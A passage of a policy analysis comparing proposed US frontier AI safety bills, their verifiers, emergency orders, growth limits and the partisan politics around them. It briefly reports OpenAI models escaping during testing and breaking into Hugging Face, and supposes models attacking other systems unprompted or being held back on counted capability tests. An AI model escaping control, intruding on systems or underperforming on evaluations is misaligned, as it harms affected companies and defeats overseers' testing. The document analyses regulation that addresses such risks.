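A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Under the draft, companies with the most advanced models would have had to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked a model it judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged that decision in federal court. A duty of care adapts well to new technology because it does not list particular tests. But a developer may not learn what counts as reasonable until a court rules.

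The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Cruz said his committee might take up legislation that month. Neither seems to have happened, and the draft was not among the three serious bills that Hashim and colleagues counted in December.

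Its chances have probably fallen since the election, because Thune will no longer control the Senate's schedule and Cruz will no longer control its Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, would normally become chair. In October she published her own framework, built on six principles, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The next Senate bill may use that framework as its starting point.

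### How the FRONTIER Act limits delay

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) divides developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report critical incidents and publish a report on each new model. A "large" developer must also write a safety plan that meets federal minimum requirements and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the plan. A "very large" developer must also hire an independent verification organization to judge whether the plan is good enough.

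To count as large, a developer must have brought in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Rep. Obernolte's announcement presents the spending test as a way to spare smaller innovators. Some companies that are exempt from California's heaviest duties would still need an audit under FRONTIER, such as one that sells $30 million a year and has spent $1 billion in three years.

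The thresholds have two weaknesses. A developer has to exceed both figures, so one that spent $30 billion but sold less than $5 billion would escape the private verifiers, however dangerous its model was. The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods let someone build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

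No one has to approve a release. The developer publishes its report, including its risk assessments, on or before the day the model comes out. The verifier reports at least every six months. If it recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to say what it will do, and the verifier then has 7 days to say whether that is enough. The developer can keep selling the model throughout this process.

The bill relies on emergency orders instead. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding, so the two together could stop a model for about four and a half months. The developer would usually get a chance to fix the problem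 first. It could also demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

These orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might rule out some of the improvised pressure that Anthropic and OpenAI faced in June, so a developer could have more certainty under FRONTIER than with no law.

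### Is FRONTIER too weak?

FRONTIER's reporting rules are stronger than California's in that they count a loss of control as a critical incident even if nobody gets hurt. Under them, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours.

The private assessments are weaker than they look. The July bill fines a very large developer up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but not for leaving a serious weakness unfixed. The government can stop a model only once the danger is imminent, and by then the model may have escaped or been stolen.

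Verifiers also apply a loose standard. A developer's precautions are "acceptable" if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Charles Jones's estimates of the extinction risk that faster growth would justify ranged from 1.9 to 35 percent, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

In a letter that ARI (2026) published on September 16, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies urged Senate leaders to have the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards. SAFE would do this, but according to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan's revised FRONTIER would not.

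### Private verifiers or government testers?

FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private verifiers, while SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies. In September, Schiff (2026) proposed something in between in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calling independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and saying the law should require them at every company.

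The main argument for private verifiers is that the science of testing is still young. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the tests the government would need don't exist yet, and that licensing verifiers would attract money and talent to develop them. A few small groups, such as METR, currently depend on whatever access companies grant them. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers", according to Capitol Releases.

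The government would still need experts. Under FRONTIER, each license applicant proposes its own methods, and the Commerce Department must find every element of the plan adequate. An agency that cannot test a model will struggle to judge how others test it. But judging a few methods takes fewer people than running every test, and the bill lets the department consult expert panels.

Competition could also make verifiers lenient. FRONTIER lets each developer choose its own verifier, and one known for strictness may find few customers. To prevent this, the bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry and to send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time. The department must also revoke a verifier's license if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable protection, unless the verifier had warned about the problem. But victims of a catastrophe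 could sue a verifier only for willful misconduct, so a careless verifier would risk little beyond losing its license.

Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that who picks the auditor matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and checked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Congress could copy this by having the Commerce Department assign verifiers and pay them out of fees on developers.

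In October Anthropic confirmed that it had circulated a draft bill in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would also let companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

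Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and concluded that Anthropic's business interests had won out. But the two proposals are closer on the power to block models. FRONTIER's emergency orders also require an imminent risk, use the same thresholds for harm, and depend partly on a verifier the developer has hired. Anthropic's list of dangers is shorter, though, because it omits chemical and nuclear weapons.

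Some in the industry oppose audits. The trade group NetChoice complained that the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft could endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. FRONTIER addresses much of this concern by letting developers black out secrets in public reports and restrict what auditors can copy or take away.

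*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of a similar OpenAI plan by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, suggests that with only about five frontier labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent than assessments by a new private industry. But it warns that a required test before release would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model.

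Under SAFE, a shortage of testers would cause either delays or superficial tests. If CAISI could examine three models at a time and five were ready, two would have to wait. Placing twenty evaluators at each of five companies would take only a hundred people, but AI companies pay far more for the skills they would need than the government usually does.

### How SAFE could limit the growth of capabilities

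SAFE is the first of these bills to directly address pacing. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which they think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Computing power is the obvious input to limit because inspectors can count chips, but developers also find ways to get more out of each chip. Suppose that each year a company quadruples its computing power and better methods triple what it gets from a given amount. Its effective computing power then grows 12-fold a year. If CAISI limited the company to doubling its computing power each year, its effective computing power would still grow 6-fold a year, and a 12-fold gain would take almost 17 months instead of 12.

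If automated research made the methods improve 10-fold a year, effective computing power would grow 20-fold a year, and a 12-fold gain would take only about 10 months. The company would advance faster under the limit than it had without one, so CAISI would probably also need to use the human-oversight power to stop automation from canceling out the limit.

A limit on capabilities would avoid this problem but would require a reliable way to measure them. A company that knew which tests counted could hold its models back on those tests while improving them at everything else.

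CAISI would also have to choose to use these powers, because the bill permits limits on growth but does not require them. An administration that opposed slowing AI down, as this one does, could leave the provision unused. The wording suggests that companies would specify the bounds themselves, so the provision's effect would depend heavily on whether CAISI could reject bounds that were too loose.

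In Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, emphasizes clear rules, outside checks and room for Utah to set its own safeguards, but does not mention a slowdown. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so the growth provision could change before they introduce the bill.

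### The 18-month wait

The commerce secretary's emergency powers under SAFE would start almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it became law. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. Li Gan's main scenario also lasts 18 months and ends with AI that beats top experts at virtually everything.

Some wait makes sense because SAFE's regulator would need time to hire evaluators and write standards for them to apply. The European Union had to postpone part of its AI Act because the standards and supervisors weren't ready.

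FRONTIER might not take effect any sooner for the largest companies, although its schedule looks faster. The July bill gives the regulator 180 days to write its main rules and developers a year to publish safety plans and arrange audits. The private assessments become compulsory up to a year after the first suitable verifier gets its license. If the rules took the full 180 days, very large developers might not need a verifier until 18 months or more after enactment.

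Congress could shorten the wait by having each duty take effect as soon as it is ready. Incident reports need little more than a form and a secure channel. FRONTIER allows 180 days to set one up, and the White House task force is already building something similar. Government tests need much more preparation, so they could start later without delaying the other duties.

### One model under three bills

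In this hypothetical, all three laws are fully in force and a very large developer starts training a new model. Each required test takes four weeks and finds nothing alarming.

| Stage | FRONTIER (July text) | SAFE | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No wait if the developer has registered and paid its fee | Possible limit on computing power or growth | No approval needed |
| In-house use | No wait | Government test, 4 weeks | No approval needed |
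| Release | Publish a report, no wait | Government test, 4 weeks | Private test, 4 weeks, then a decision |
| Ordinary delay | None | Up to 8 weeks, plus any growth limit | 4 weeks, plus the time to decide |

Under FRONTIER, the developer could finish training the model, use it internally and release it without waiting for anyone's approval. It would send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, and its verifier could examine the model at any stage. The paperwork would take staff time but would not delay the model.

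Under MONITOR, the wait comes at the end. If the verifiers started work during training, they might finish by the time the model was ready. The official decision could take much longer than the four-week test, so a firm deadline would greatly limit the delay, as extra staff and deadlines did for FDA drug reviews.

SAFE's delay could also be shorter than its eight-week maximum, because embedded evaluators could do much of their work during training, and the second test could build on the first. But the delay can also slow later models, because a developer that cannot use a model in-house for four weeks cannot use it to help build the next one during that time. With two new generations a year, the developer could lose up to eight weeks of progress annually. MONITOR would delay the product, but the developer could continue its research.

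Suppose instead that the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under SAFE and MONITOR, the developer could not release it until the testers or the regulator were satisfied. Under FRONTIER, a verifier that judged the danger imminent would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model. That might be quick enough if the verifier found the danger early, but if it did so only at its next six-monthly assessment, the model might already have been on sale for months.

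SAFE would also make a developer liable if its released model broke into another company's computers by itself, even if nobody intended the attack. This would give developers a reason to keep monitoring a model after it has passed its tests.

The July break-in might have happened under any of the three bills, because OpenAI's models escaped while the company was testing them. But SAFE's evaluators would have been inside the company at the time, and might have noticed the break-in before Hugging Face did.

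## Does presenting AI safety as nonpartisan help to get safeguards enacted?

Presenting AI safety as nonpartisan probably helps, but it has not yet produced a federal frontier safety law. While Donald Trump is president, such a law needs either his signature or many Republican votes to override his veto, and both are harder to get for a bill that looks like a Democratic victory. But goodwill between the parties gives Trump no reason to sign. Democrats may have to create one by making it politically damaging for Republicans to oppose safeguards.

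### Why many advocates avoid choosing a party

Safeguards need Republican votes mainly because of the Senate, where ending debate on a bill takes 60 votes. On the morning after the midterms, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. With 56 senators they would need four Republicans to end debate, and with 54 they would need six. Even on Hashim's figures, overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. A simple majority of senators could scrap the 60-vote rule, but the president could still veto bills.

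In *The Limits of Party* (2020), the political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee found that majority parties in Congress seldom enact their priorities when most of the minority party opposes them. Majority parties usually either win over some of the minority or fail.

A law that both parties support may also last longer. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest American climate law, in 2022 without any Republican votes, and three years later a Republican Congress ended many of its clean-energy tax credits early. The Affordable Care Act also passed without Republican votes, yet it has survived repeated attempts to repeal it. However, millions of people would have noticed losing the health insurance it gave them, while few voters would notice if Congress repealed a duty to test frontier models.

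### The House caucus

The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is the clearest attempt to apply this approach. A caucus is an informal group of lawmakers that can't send bills to the floor or compel anyone to testify. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, this one will develop safety bills, endorse existing bipartisan ones and give members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute. It will also have developers, experts and officials brief members after a serious AI incident. These briefings could matter most, because members of both parties could form a view before their leaders take a position.

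The caucus has 21 Democrats and 8 Republicans, or about one in ten House Democrats and one in 27 House Republicans. Smalley's count of the founding members implies 19 Democrats and 7 Republicans because it leaves out the three co-chairs. Three of the eight Republicans represent Utah, which has only four House seats, so the caucus's Republican support is also geographically narrow.

The caucus's members want quite different things. Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently, while Jay Obernolte helped write the June draft that would have overridden state laws. The caucus's promise of "targeted guardrails" is vague enough for both to accept. Joining does not commit a member to vote for any bill, although Moran, Obernolte and Celeste Maloy have put their names to frontier AI bills or drafts.

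The launch announcement set no date for a law. Hashim expects Congress to pass one in the first few months of 2027, requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. That would be very fast for a new Congress. It also depends on Trump, and Hashim thinks Trump might sign because he hates losing and may blame his advisers for the midterms.

### How climate change became a party issue and the ozone layer did not

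Climate change is the precedent that worries advocates most, because it did not start out as a party issue. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, then the Republican presidential candidate, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Four years later the Senate approved the United Nations climate treaty with hardly any opposition.

The partisan split came later. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the Clinton administration campaigned for the Kyoto climate agreement in autumn 1997. Overall opinion barely changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved further apart. By 2008, the share of Democrats who said that global warming was already having effects was more than 30 percentage points higher than the share of Republicans who said so.

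Democratic politicians may have contributed to Republican voters' skepticism about climate change, which people often blame on skeptical Republican politicians. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that Democratic politicians' messages were more common in climate coverage than Republican politicians' messages, and that Republican voters tended to become more skeptical after hearing more from Democrats. Timing alone cannot prove a cause, but it suggests that voters react against the other party's leaders as well as follow their own.

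Presidents can divide Congress in a similar way. In *Dividers, Not Uniters* (2008), Lee found that Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 were more likely to split by party when the issue was on the president's agenda, even if it had little to do with ideology. Trump has already put AI on his agenda, so advocates cannot keep the issue out of party politics just by avoiding partisan language. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that his administration has also attacked effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose followers worry about AI, for promoting AI "doom". These attacks give Republican voters a group to distrust, whatever they think about testing models.

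Protection of the ozone layer, by contrast, won support from both parties. In 1974, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the layer. DuPont, the largest producer, fought regulation for years but supported international limits in 1986, when substitutes looked feasible. Ronald Reagan, who generally disliked regulation, backed the Montreal Protocol to limit the gases, and the Senate approved it 83 to 0 in 1988. In 2020, Trump signed a law, which many manufacturers wanted, to phase down the climate-warming gases that had replaced chlorofluorocarbons.

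The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that costs explain much of the difference. American estimates put the cost of the ozone agreement at about $21 billion and its benefits to Americans at more than $3 trillion. The estimates he used for Kyoto put the cost to the United States far above the benefits.

On this view, which safeguard advocates choose matters more than how they present it. Incident reports and audits are more like the ozone agreement, because they cost little and several leading companies accept them. A pause is more like Kyoto, because it would impose large, visible costs on an industry that a Republican president has championed. Nonpartisan language might keep a coalition together for audits, but probably not for a pause.

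### The case for partisan pressure

In the LessWrong post *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) argues that politicians look better when they adopt a popular position, and that their support doesn't make the position look worse. Trump backed down on tariffs and on federal operations in Minneapolis after intense partisan criticism, because voters disliked both policies. When Sanders came out against Flock's surveillance cameras, many right-wing users wrote that they couldn't stand him but agreed. garrison also argues that Trump will resist anything he thinks would hurt the stock market, so changing his position requires support from people with very large audiences, and many of those people are partisan.

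The premise fits AI, since most adults wanted slower development in all five polls compared in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026). The examples fit less well, because tariffs can raise prices within weeks, whereas few voters have felt any harm from a frontier model. Trump could also reverse a tariff by himself and call it a deal, but an AI law would limit his discretion. And research on climate opinion suggests that a partisan champion sometimes hurts an issue.

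Trump softened his tone after the midterm defeat, which gives the theory some support. But the defeat cannot fully explain the change, because he had accepted guardrails in principle before he called the danger a hoax.

garrison also favors funding right-wing groups that worry about AI, and thinks most would accept money from a donor who also supports the other side. garrison and nonpartisan advocates disagree mainly about whether Democrats should hold back their criticism.

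Some advocates want Democrats to attack over AI because they think it will win elections. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) describes a populist faction that wants to make the industry's money a political liability and Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) predicted in September that the president's position would eventually hurt him politically. Neither party has a clear reputation on AI yet, so either could still gain one.

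A party that benefits from a disagreement has less reason to settle it. If Trump vetoed a popular safety bill in 2027, Democrats could campaign on the veto in 2028. Some Democrats might prefer that to passing a weaker bill that he would sign.

### Do cross-party bills have to be weak?

Critics of consensus can cite the House task force that Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries set up in February 2024. It had 12 members from each party, and its 273-page report made more than 80 recommendations, according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025). But Axios (2024) found that the report mostly offered broad principles instead of specific policies, at a time when Republicans wanted a hands-off approach. Because the parties had equal numbers, either could presumably keep anything it disliked out of the report.

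Democrats disagree about how much to compromise. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* reported that some were working with Republicans while others proposed sweeping rules, and that a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Critics could also note that OpenAI was the most supportive backer of the cross-party Senate talks in September, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). A company's support would make a skeptic read a bill more carefully, though it doesn't prove that the bill is weak.

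Trahan has tried both approaches, and her FRONTIER Act has had no Republican sponsor since she revised it to let stronger state laws stand.

On the other hand, some cross-party proposals are among the strictest, including the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the SAFE AI Act. Sponsors can fairly easily find one Republican who wants strict rules. The pressure to weaken a bill comes later, when they need a fourth or sixth Republican senator, and then when they need Trump's support.

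Anger in both parties doesn't guarantee a law. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes a warning from technology journalist Casey Newton that Congress never passed meaningful regulation after the post-2016 debate over social media, which left judges and juries to regulate the platforms. Democrats mostly complained that the companies removed too little content, and Republicans that they removed too much. The two parties are closer on frontier AI, because members of both at least want the models tested.

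### What the campaign money did

Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, doubts that Congress will regulate AI companies properly, however the issue is framed. In a reply to a post by Dario Amodei, quoted by Newsweek, Massie wrote, "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," and complained that technology executives fund politicians and write the laws for their own industry.

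The industry's money reached the midterms mainly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The two biggest networks, Leading the Future and Public First, each had one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Although the two networks fight each other, both support some guardrails and agree on the need to protect children online, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

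The table shows how the networks fared in the general-election races that Gage singles out.

| Network | Who is behind it | What it wants | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Light federal rules that override state laws | Lost with Republicans in the South Carolina Senate race and in House seats in Montana and North Carolina; won with a Democrat in Florida |
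| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding rules for frontier developers | Won with four Democrats in House races; lost with four Republicans in House races; won with a Republican senator in Nebraska |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers and teachers' unions | To make AI money toxic | All five candidates it opposed lost, including one Democrat |
| Tomorrow Together | A former Harris campaign official and others | To make AI money toxic | All six candidates it opposed lost, all of them Republicans |

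Public First tried hardest to be nonpartisan, but its results split almost entirely by party, with the Democrats it backed winning and the Republicans losing. One of the winners was Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills and will now serve in the House. Because its Republicans lost, fewer Republicans in office will have been elected with a safety group's help.

In the most revealing race, Florida's 25th district, the AI industry group Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and the safety group Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won in what was supposedly a terrible year for the industry, probably because voters cared more about party than about who had paid for the advertising.

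Mike Rogers, the Michigan Republican who had called for slower AI development, also lost. About $1 million of his support came from Alliance for a Better Future, a group that favors the AI industry, so donors don't always choose candidates for what they say about frontier models.

Donors are divided over AI safety, so Massie's picture of them as sharing one interest is too simple. By November 6, groups that favored safety or wanted to punish the industry had spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million from the industry's side, according to Gage. But Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network, so much of the safety money also came from an AI company. A member of Congress who does what Public First wants could still be helping a donor write its own rules, as Massie fears.

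Money can also influence politicians who never receive any. Before the election, the technology writer Molly White said the super PACs were largely trying to send a message to other candidates who might take a side on regulation, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Hashim thinks lawmakers will now fear the industry's groups less. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026), but it still has more than $20 million and says it is aiming for 2028.

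### Why the results cannot isolate AI's effect

Republicans lost more than 40 House seats, and most of those losses had nothing to do with AI super PACs. Newton's reasons for the defeat include high prices, the war with Iran, corruption and the administration's closeness to the technology industry. In a year like that, a group could very easily pick Republicans who would lose.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed nine Republicans between them, counting Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who was on both lists, only once. If the groups' money had no effect and each candidate had an 80 percent chance of losing, all nine would lose about 13 percent of the time. With a 90 percent chance each, all nine would lose about 39 percent of the time. These figures treat the races as independent, but a national wave pushes them all in the same direction, which makes nine losses more likely.

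Super PACs can also easily inflate their win rates by backing favorites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. By late October, AI groups had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, where they could have learned something from the results, according to an Intercept analysis summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

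Primaries should be a better test, since all the candidates belong to the same party. The most expensive was in New York's 12th district in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him, according to Stan. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not have a clear choice on the issue.

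Some of the advertising didn't mention AI either. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Leading the Future's Republican arm promoted Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas, as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior", with only a reference to technology investment to "defeat China". Winning votes with an advertisement like that doesn't show that the voters oppose safeguards.

Gage cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined the two, so the result may largely reflect opposition to data centers, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. To find out whether a position on frontier safety wins or loses votes, researchers would have to compare candidates of the same party in similar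 districts who took different positions. Few candidates said enough about frontier models for such a comparison.

### What cross-party work has produced so far

By early December, cooperation between the parties had produced letters, drafts and the caucus, but no frontier safety statute. In a September 16 letter, seven Democrats and three Republicans urged House leaders to advance AI safety legislation before "true catastrophes occur" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). They pointed out that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills.

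Cross-party work has been better at blocking measures than at enacting safeguards. In a statement published by ALXnow, Beyer credited "robust bipartisan opposition" with defeating the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. That defeat left states free to act, but the three states with frontier laws, California, New York and Illinois, all have Democratic governors and legislatures. Single-party control may therefore have done more for safeguards so far than bipartisan cooperation.

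That record isn't a fair test of nonpartisanship in Congress, though, because Republican leaders decided which bills reached the floor in 2025 and 2026, and Democrats who preferred confrontation didn't get a federal law either. In January, Democratic leaders will be able to bring a frontier AI bill to a vote in both houses for the first time since the warnings of 2026.

Congress has passed a narrower AI law with support from both parties. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires online platforms to remove them. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored it, the House passed it 409 to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025. His wife had campaigned for it, so he could share the credit, and it did nothing to slow AI development.

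Cruz and Klobuchar also negotiated the unpublished Senate draft on frontier models, but Trump had no similar reason to want it. A new bill could give him a reason by turning the internal controls and outside audits in his accord with the AI companies into legal duties. Trump could then claim the law as his own, and Democrats could add the penalties that the accord lacks.
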